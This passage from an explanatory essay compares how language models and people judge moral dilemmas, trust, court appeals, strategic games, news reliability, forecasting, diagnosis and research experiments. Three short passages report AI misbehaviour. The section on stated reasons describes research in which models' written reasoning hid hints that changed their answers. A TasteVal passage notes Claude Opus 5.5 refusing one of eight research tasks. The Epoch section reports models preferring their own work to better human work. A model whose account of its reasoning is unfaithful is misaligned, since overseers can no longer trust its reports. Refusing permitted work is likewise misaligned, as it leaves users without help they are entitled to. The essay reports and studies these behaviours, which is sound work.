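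Oh and Demberg changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". In Llama 2 7B, this reversed almost every apparent preference, because the model nearly always picked "(B)" or gave no valid answer. They also found that the option that saved more people came first about three times as often as second in the original scenarios, so a model that always picked the first option would have appeared to prefer saving more lives.

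They then balanced the scenarios and presented each one to four open models in 16 formulations. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 for only 12.6% of the scenarios, and the other three did so for 1.3% or less. When the two groups differed in only one respect, changing the format altered Llama 3.1 70B's choice between people and pets 16% of the time on average, between more and fewer lives 22%, between ages 59%, and between genders 70%. When one option killed people and the other spared them, the model chose correctly more than 99% of the time under the "Case" labels. Its preferences for people over pets and for saving more lives are therefore fairly stable, but its apparent views on age and gender are mostly a result of the format.

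The objection applies to some of Cheung and colleagues' results more than others, though it was not aimed at their work. It doesn't undermine the yes–no bias, which is itself a case of a label changing the answer. The finding of omission bias also holds up reasonably well, because the bias reappeared when the researchers varied the wording. The claim that models are more altruistic than people is the weakest, because it comes from Study 1 and depends heavily on whether the altruistic option required action.

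### Moral judgement in newer models

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car and badly injured it. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely waits for your word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer the reverse. Giving the same answer to both questions is inconsistent, because the two answers lead to opposite outcomes for the deer.

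| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model that answered at random would say "yes" to both as often as "no" to both. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o come close to this balance, so their inconsistency has no clear direction. The other three say "no" to both far more often than "yes" to both. Cheung and colleagues had found GPT-4o to be biased, so its low figure here is surprising and suggests that the size of the bias depends a good deal on the choice of dilemmas.

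The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues had another model answer each dilemma as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only those on which the philosophers firmly disagreed. On dilemmas drawn at random from the full pool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to both versions only 8.3% of the time. A more serious limitation is that "no" always means doing nothing in this test, so the results could reflect either omission bias or a habit of saying "no". The test also had no human participants, so it cannot show whether these models are still more biased than people.

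Requiring step-by-step reasoning raised the share of consistent answers from 64% to 72% on average in a group of eight mostly smaller or older models. Double "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%, but double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%, so some of the bias had only changed direction. Asking the models to state a moral principle before the verdict had a similar effect. Asking for a quick verdict and then for the best case against it raised double "no" answers to 40%. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that starts with "no" uses the later steps to justify it.

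Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think such results have made researchers too pessimistic. They reuse MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. The free-form answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68% and 72%. Zhu and Lazar object that the models and the philosophers had different tasks, since nobody puts every relevant consideration into one essay. When they asked the models to write such lists, the lists covered between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points and often added points the philosophers had left out.

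The comparison is fairer, but it may be too easy. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test that barely distinguishes these two models is weak evidence of how well either of them reasons. A model that knows which considerations matter can also still have the biases above. It could list everything relevant to the deer, including the animal's suffering and your responsibility for the accident, and then base its advice on how the question was worded.

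Models also don't seem to apply one moral theory throughout, though people often assume that an AI will always maximise the number of lives saved. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. Both models switched between utilitarian and deontological answers from one scenario to the next. Twelve scenarios are too few to establish what makes a model switch.

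### Whom do models trust?

In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) compared how language models and people judge individuals. They described people who varied in competence, integrity and benevolence, then asked the models and the human participants how much to lend to a small business owner, whether to trust a babysitter, how to rate a boss and how much to donate to a charity's founder. The study included more than 43,000 simulated decisions and about a thousand human participants, according to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026).

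Models and people both favoured those who seemed able and honest. But people tended to merge the three traits into one impression of a good or bad person, whereas the models weighed each trait more separately. The models' decisions were also more extreme and easier to predict from the traits. Some of this difference is to be expected, because a thousand people differ from one another in ways that repeated runs of one model do not. It is hard to say which approach is better. Judging the traits separately should help a lender, who has no reason to think that a kind applicant is good at bookkeeping. It may help less in choosing a babysitter, if parents are right that serious doubts about honesty outweigh everything else.

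When two descriptions differed only in age, religion or gender, the models sometimes reached different decisions, particularly about money. They often favoured older people, though they sometimes did the reverse, and religion also affected the amounts. These biases were stronger and more systematic than those of the human participants. Systematic bias can do more damage than the same amount of scattered prejudice. If one loan officer treats an applicant unfairly, another may not, but every lender that uses the same model will repeat its error.

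Models sometimes disagreed about the same person, with one rewarding a trait that another penalised. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes similar differences on ethical dilemmas, where Claude has a reputation as the conscientious model, Grok as the obedient one and GPT as the pragmatic one. An employer who picks a model to screen applicants is therefore also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, which qualities will count.

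### Rules and sympathy in court

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, taken from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that they find it difficult to set aside their feelings about a defendant, as they are supposed to. Law students in the earlier experiment decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

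The model did better by the standard judges say they follow. But experienced judges may have learned that a rule sometimes produces a bad result, and sympathy could be one way they notice it. We can't tell from the experiment whether this or favouritism explains their decisions, and it tested only one model, from 2024, on one case. The result does fit Katz and Zamir's finding that models told to follow the law largely ignored fairness. A model like this could help someone deciding whether to appeal work out what the precedents require, but it could be poor at predicting what the court will do.

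### Do models expect too much of people?

Economists study how people anticipate each other with a game called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If you expect the others to pick at random, their average will be about 50 and you should pick about 33. If you expect everyone else to have worked this out, you should pick 22. In general, a player who reasons *k* steps ahead picks

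$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which gives 33, 22, 15 and 10 for the first four steps and gets ever closer to zero. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) uses this formula to estimate from a player's number how many steps the player has reasoned. If everyone is perfectly rational and knows that the others are too, everyone picks zero.

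*Strategizing with AI* (Iuliia Alekseenko, Dmitry Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) found that most models, but not Llama, picked lower numbers than people had in classic versions of the game. The models also adjusted their numbers to how sophisticated their opponents were supposed to be.

A lower number shows more steps of reasoning, but it does not always win. Suppose nine people pick numbers that average 35, and a model picks 5. The average of all ten is (9 × 35 + 5)/10 = 32, so the target is two-thirds of that, or about 21. The model misses by 16, so a person who picked 33 and missed by 12 would beat it. To win, a player has to judge correctly how far the others will reason.

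With only two players, the lower number always wins, so zero can never lose. If the numbers are 20 and 60, for example, the average is 40 and the target is about 27, which is much closer to 20. Alekseenko and colleagues found that every model still failed to play zero reliably in this version. The models may have been following the pattern of the larger game, whose solution appears in many textbooks, without identifying the simpler solution to this one.

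People expect models to be rational. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), the same participants played against other people and against models, and chose lower numbers against the models. Participants who reasoned well in the two-player game were more likely to change their play.

Outside such games, models tend to overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and three other models predict or simulate a large set of decisions that people had made. The models' answers were closer to the choices that would maximize expected value than to people's actual choices. People make a similar mistake about each other. When models and people inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, their inferences agreed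 closely.

This agreement can make the error hard to notice. If you ask a model why your sister turned down a good job, it may say that she must value her free time highly. You may find this convincing because you would have reasoned the same way, even though she may have panicked or forgotten the deadline. These models were from 2024 and mostly lacked today's long reasoning, but Shapira and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people in bargaining and other repeated games, so there is little reason to expect that the problem has gone away.

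### Experts or algorithms

An AI adviser may also have to say whose judgement to rely on, for instance when a cardiologist and a diagnostic program disagree. In experiments that predate language models, people often avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms were more accurate than the human alternative. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested whether models share this aversion, both in what they say and in what they choose.

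Researchers asked eight models from 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. All eight rated the human expert higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by each, with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two in six of the tasks. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the more accurate one in half the cases. Most models now favoured the algorithm, sometimes when its record was clearly worse. When both predictors were algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference between them, so the "human" label seems to have caused the difference.

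In January 2026, the researchers repeated both experiments with larger and smaller versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The chance that a model backed the stronger predictor, calculated here from the regression coefficients that Bo and colleagues report, changed as follows:

| Models | Human has the better record | Algorithm has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
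| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The newer models read the records far better, and their remaining preference for algorithms is small enough to be due to chance. Their ratings changed direction: all the newer models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse, though the average gap was close to zero. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and a friendlier public attitude to AI in the training data may both have contributed, but they tested neither explanation.

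The stated ratings reversed within two years, and they were never based on evidence about a particular doctor or program. A patient who wants a model's help choosing between the two should give it both track records, if they exist, and ask which has been right more often.

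## When a model and a person agree, have they judged in the same way?

An adviser's track record is a guide to new cases only if whatever made the adviser right still works on them. Suppose two editors rate news sites. One checks a sample of stories against other sources, while the other goes by each site's reputation. They may agree on every well-known site for years, so their ratings would not reveal that they use different methods. If a respected site's new owner then starts publishing made-up stories, the first editor will notice, but the second will keep recommending the site until its reputation falls.

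A model that agrees with experts throughout a test could still fail its users. If it reached its verdicts differently from the experts, it may disagree with them on cases unlike those in the test.

### Rating the news

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, looked for such a difference. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". The models were Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers compared the models' answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts score outlets on accuracy, editorial standards and transparency.

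The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. The models also rejected reliable outlets on the political right more often than those in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues suspect that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models mark down reliable right-leaning journalism that uses some of the same vocabulary. They don't attribute the pattern to partisanship.

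Two results suggest that the models rely on associations between words. First, the researchers had each model list the keywords behind its ratings. For unreliable outlets these often included "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state", while GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often gave "local news" as a mark of reliability. Second, the researchers gave the models only the web address, without the homepage. Gemini's F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier has no misses or false alarms, fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. A model that does almost as well without the page probably relies heavily on what its training data contained about the outlet. This is the second editor's method. It has some merit, since a bad reputation is evidence, but it will fail on new outlets and on old ones that have changed.

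To compare the steps as well as the verdicts, Loru and colleagues had 50 people in Rome with no fact-checking training follow the same procedure as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, scored the outlet on each criterion and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The comparison covered 27 Italian outlets. Both the people and Gemini put factual accuracy first. Gemini then tended to favour transparency about ownership, which people often ranked last. People gave more weight to emotional language and professional writing.

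Gemini rejected every outlet that NewsGuard rated unreliable, but also many reliable ones. The people's ratings were not clearly related to NewsGuard's. Gemini rejected 77% of the outlets that the people had rated reliable, so the model and the people often disagreed. The people relied more on tone and style than Gemini did. Gemini considered who owned the outlets, which is closer to how professional fact-checkers work.

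The paper concludes only that the models "may rely on" word associations. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, went further in the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writing that models often match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The article also gives the impression that all six models did the same task as the 50 people, but only Gemini 2.0 Flash followed their procedure.

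### Are a model's stated reasons its real ones?

The keywords have another weakness as evidence: the models produced them when asked to explain their verdicts, and an explanation may not describe what led to the verdict. For example, the models named words from the homepage as decisive, yet they rated outlets nearly as well without reading a homepage.

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Reasoning models have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When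 a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and that of DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

A model's written reasoning may also just defend a verdict it has already given. Lee and colleagues suspected this of models that answered moral dilemmas first and reasoned afterwards. Good reasoning doesn't show how a model reached its verdict either, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal expert found nothing unsound in pairs of analyses that reached opposite results.

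Written reasoning can still be useful. In a long calculation, the later steps depend on the earlier ones, so the model probably relies on the text to reach its answer. The doubt is greatest when a model could have reached its verdict without writing the steps. A user can test a stated reason by changing it. If a model advises against a flat because of the long commute, the user can start a new conversation and describe the same flat with a short commute. If the advice stays the same, the commute probably didn't decide it.

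### Seven proposed differences

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) turn the findings about news into a general theory. They divide judgement into seven stages and argue that people and models differ at every one.

| Stage | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text |
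| Parsing | Grasp a situation and the people in it | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Remember events and have an intuitive sense of objects and minds | Hold statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what might have been | Follow correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an answer |
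| Value | Have an identity and something at stake | Predict likely text, with nothing at stake |

They call the resulting condition epistemia, in which plausible wording replaces checking and users feel they know something without having judged it themselves.

Some of these differences are hard to deny. A financial adviser, unlike a model, can lose a licence over bad advice. Others are claims about ability that tests could overturn, particularly those on causality and metacognition. A model must always output something, but that output can be "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such a sentence is only more text, with no inner sense of uncertainty behind it. But users mainly need the model to say it when its answer would have been wrong, and researchers can measure whether it does.

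They also hold that epistemia persists when a model's answers are accurate and well calibrated. If so, no test of the answers could count against the theory, and the theory can't predict how often a model will be wrong. It is more useful as a warning that users may skip the checking once they have a finished answer.

### The case against the seven differences

In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept that warning but think the comparison behind it is unfair, because it sets a person who has colleagues, instruments and institutions against a model with none of these. Individual people also reason from correlations, express too much confidence and make up respectable reasons for what they already believe. Science and medicine are reliable largely because records, replication and hostile review catch these errors. Astronomers also depend on telescopes, even though telescopes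 don't see the way people do. So Cabitza and Colombo would ask which part of the work people have given to the model, and who checks the result. The experiment in Rome supports their view, since its untrained participants, working alone, did no better than chance by NewsGuard's standard.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that we should judge whether AI understands in the same way we judge whether other people do. They say we infer people's understanding from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside their heads (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

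In a comment on that page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could hold a good reply to anything one might type and still not be intelligent. Maudlin argues that behaviour is good evidence of understanding in people because we already know that they work much as we do. This seems right, so good answers can't prove that a model understands. But behaviour can't prove that a model lacks understanding either. The people in Rome used different criteria from professional fact-checkers, and nobody would conclude that they don't understand the news, so using different criteria is equally weak evidence against a model's understanding.

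A further reply is that models solve problems nobody had solved before. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus attribute AI's correct proofs for isolated open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, to fast search and the recombination of known techniques. They add that some of Erdős's problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. Recombination may well be part of the explanation, as it is for much human mathematics. But word associations do not obviously explain a new proof, in which every step has to hold.

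A model's success in mathematics is weaker evidence of how it forms advice. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and developers can reward a model for correct proofs during training. No one can check advice about whether to trust a newspaper or take a job in the same way. The same model could reason carefully about a theorem but go by reputation when it rates a news site.

Both camps accept that models learn differently from people. Leon Bergen, who wrote the defence of AI with Chen and Belkin, told Erika Johnson of UC San Diego that models "learned about the world through processes unlike human learning". The camps disagree about whether this difference means a model cannot understand anything.

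### Centaur and the limits of prediction

A model might match people so closely, choice by choice, that a shared process becomes the best explanation. Centaur is the most ambitious attempt at such a match. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained a Llama model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Researchers usually predict such choices with cognitive models such as prospect theory, each a small set of equations for how people decide in one kind of task. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary.

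Critics of Centaur accept that it predicts well but deny that this explains anything. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. They note that Binz and colleagues first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, then toned down the claim on publication. A January 2026 study, reported in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, suggests Centaur may have been very good at memorising patterns. People have habits, such as repeating whichever choice was last rewarded, and a program can use these to predict what they will do without weighing anything as a person does.

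*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) compared Centaur with general-purpose models on one decision task, using negative log-likelihood, a score that falls as a model gives more probability to the choices people made. Llama Maverick's score was within 0.028 of Centaur's, which means Centaur gave those choices only about 3% more probability on average, and the gap could be due to chance. All the general-purpose models in the comparison also beat the cognitive model. If different models can predict people about equally well, a good score can't show that any one of them shares the human process.

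A simulator can be useful without judging the way people do. Musslick (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein accurately without modelling how the protein folds. On this view, a simulated participant has to reproduce the patterns found in people, including in experiments it was not trained on. If Centaur does this, it would be useful to a psychologist planning a study or a shop testing a price. That would not be a reason to take its advice, because a model that predicts people's choices also predicts their mistakes.

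### Similar results with less variation

Models can also match people's results while varying much less. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet act as sellers in an auction that people had played in earlier experiments. In each of 60 rounds, the seller sets a reserve price, the lowest acceptable bid. The highest bidder wins if their bid meets the reserve price, and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater. The researchers ran 40 copies of each model and gave each copy the age, gender and other details of a real participant.

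| Seller | Average profit per round | Average reserve price | Standard deviation of reserve price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.8 | 27.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 23.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 16.1 | 11.7 |

Profits were similar, but people's prices varied two to three times as much as the copies' did. Giving the copies different personal details did little to make them differ. When the researchers gave each copy the first 30 rounds of a real person's game and told it to continue in the same style, its prices varied more, but still less than people's.

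Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha describe the models as converging on rational, profit-maximising behaviour. This fits their second task, ordering newspapers to sell, where the models stayed close to the best quantity, but it fits the auction less well. The reserve price with the highest expected profit works out at about 42 under one of the paper's two bid distributions and 63 under the other, whatever the number of bidders. The models' average reserve prices were further below these levels than people's were. The models still earned as much as people, mainly because competition sets the price when there are several bidders. With a single bidder, the seller earns only the reserve price, which GPT-4o set at 2 on average.

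So the models were less noisy than people but more biased. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of the study written for managers, adds that models over-react to small changes in a situation. The auction results don't support this claim, because people raised their prices further than the models did when more bidders took part.

### One adviser for a thousand people

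Low noise has a cost when many people use the same model. Suppose 1,000 people face the same question, such as whether to sell a fund after a fall in the market, and each follows an adviser that is wrong 10% of the time. On average 100 of them will be wrong, whether they share an adviser or not. But the number can vary a little or a lot around that average. If there are *n* people, each is wrong with probability *p*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number who are wrong is

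$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

and the share who are wrong varies as much as it would among only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. For the 1,000 people this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Average number wrong | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate, independent advisers) | 100 | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 165 | 3.3 |
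| 1 (one adviser, same answer to all) | 100 | 300 | 1 |

If 1,000 people each consult an independent adviser that is right 90% of the time, the number who are wrong will almost never exceed 130. Those people can discover the error by talking to their neighbours, most of whom got better advice. If all 1,000 share one such adviser, they will all be wrong together 10% of the time, and comparing notes will only reassure them. If the wrong advice is to sell, they will also all sell at once. Even a correlation of 0.3 between the advisers' errors removes most of the protection, because 1,000 such advisers are equivalent to about three independent ones.

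Real models come closer to the last row on some tasks than on others. In the auction, repeated runs of the same model gave prices and profits that correlated above 0.99. On the hard legal appeals, models often contradicted themselves, so two people who asked the same question could get opposite answers. This inconsistency makes errors less alike across runs, but it does not reduce a bias that affects every run.

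Different models can make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than one might hope. In Loru and colleagues' experiment, six models from five developers made the same kind of error about right-leaning outlets. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than random guessing would produce. The larger and more accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Someone who checks one leading model's advice with another may therefore get the same mistake twice, and a person who has not seen either answer is more likely to catch it.

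## Who judges better on real decisions?

A model may reach its judgements in a strange way and still be right more often than the people it advises. To test this, researchers need cases with known outcomes and people who judged the same cases under similar conditions. They have both for forecasting and, with more gaps, for diagnosing patients and choosing scientific experiments.

### Forecasting

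Forecasters commit to a probability before anyone knows the outcome, so a model can't have seen the answer in training. The usual grade is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose you say there is an 80% chance that the central bank will cut interest rates by June. If it does, you score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, you score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25.

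A forecaster needs more than good calibration to get a low score. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, because only the second distinguishes days when rain is likely from days when it isn't, which helps people decide when to take an umbrella.

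ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 the best model in its sample, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, where lower is better. Models had by then overtaken the median forecast of the general public, and the institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

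The institute reckons they did so slightly early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The others had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and with a p-value of 0.14 a real difference is still quite possible.

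The benchmark has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from records such as share prices, and they favour systems that can look up a lot of past data. On a preliminary table for these questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Market questions come from platforms where crowds estimate the probability of coming events, and they more often need judgement about one-off events. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), published by the superforecasters' own firm, Good Judgment, reports that the superforecasters still led on market questions in spring 2026, with an error score of about 0.039 against 0.059. The second score is 50% higher, but the difference in forecasts is small. Always giving 80% to the outcome that then happened would score about 0.039, and always giving it 76% would score about 0.059. By July, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above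 the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. The AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Superforecasters quoted in the firm's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that several new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but the objections are fair. The institute itself warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

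*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that forecasters see the current market price when they answer a market question. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them did worse than that price. None reliably beat it after correction for the number of tests, not even Cassi's system or the superforecasters' median, which came closest. A tie between those two on market questions may therefore only mean that neither adds much to the market price. Anyone with a question that a prediction market covers could just look up the price.

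Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives a separate estimate that the top human forecasters were still slightly ahead in July and that AI would match them in about six months. Overall, the evidence suggests that the best systems and the best people are roughly equal.

Most people also don't use these systems. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model turn them into a final probability. Someone who types the same question into a chatbot gets one run of one model. But that person would otherwise usually rely on their own hunch, not a panel of superforecasters, and models' forecasts became more accurate than the general public's in 2025.

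### Diagnosis

The evidence on open-ended diagnosis is older and much thinner. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the research on doctors and AI and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. On written cases, doctors scored 74% for diagnostic reasoning without AI and hardly better when they could consult GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may well do better.

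A written case leaves out much of a doctor's work, though, because somebody has already talked to the patient, examined them and written down what seemed to matter. A model that reasons well from a good summary might do badly with a frightened patient who mentions the important symptom last. The doctors' 74% also doesn't measure how often they are wrong in practice. Sánchez cites an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about 5% of outpatients in the United States, or 12 million adults a year, which is a much smaller share than the trial might suggest.

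Two narrower programs, neither of them a language model, performed very differently on real patients. One looks for eye damage in people with diabetes, without a specialist checking its readings. In a trial with 900 people, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease. At those rates, if 10% of the people screened had the disease, about half of its alarms would be false. The other program, already in use in hospitals, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, its area under the curve was 0.63. This means that if you randomly picked one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the program would give the first a higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

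So a model can beat doctors on paper, but the trial says little about who would do better in a clinic.

### Choosing experiments

Researchers constantly have to decide which experiment to run next and how to interpret the last one. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this kind of judgement on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field first. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt at each became the human standard.

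Neither the experts nor the models wrote any code. They described each experiment to the same coding agent, which ran it and reported the results. Everyone had at most 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, within 120 hours of ordinary time. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing each side needed:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needed to reach score } s}{\text{hours the model needed to reach score } s}$$

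Here *s* is the final score of whichever side did worse. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach their final score and the model passes that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a wide 95% interval (1.15 to 4.37) because multipliers vary greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so its average covers the other seven. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

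The 2.3 multiplier measures speed, not the quality of the model's final results. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, measured against the expert's, has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

The experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the experts nor the models were very original. None of the experts' final submissions contained a novel component, nor did any in a sample of 540 from models.

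On all eight problems, the researcher could see a reliable score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of them and tested two older models again. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts had been able to see the score, so the comparison put the models at a disadvantage, and four problems are too few to rule out chance. But if Opus 5.5's multiplier fell as much, most of its lead would disappear.

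### Work without a scoreboard

Tests at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, give a less flattering picture. The group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every case. (It had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right.)

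Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own draft may not help much.

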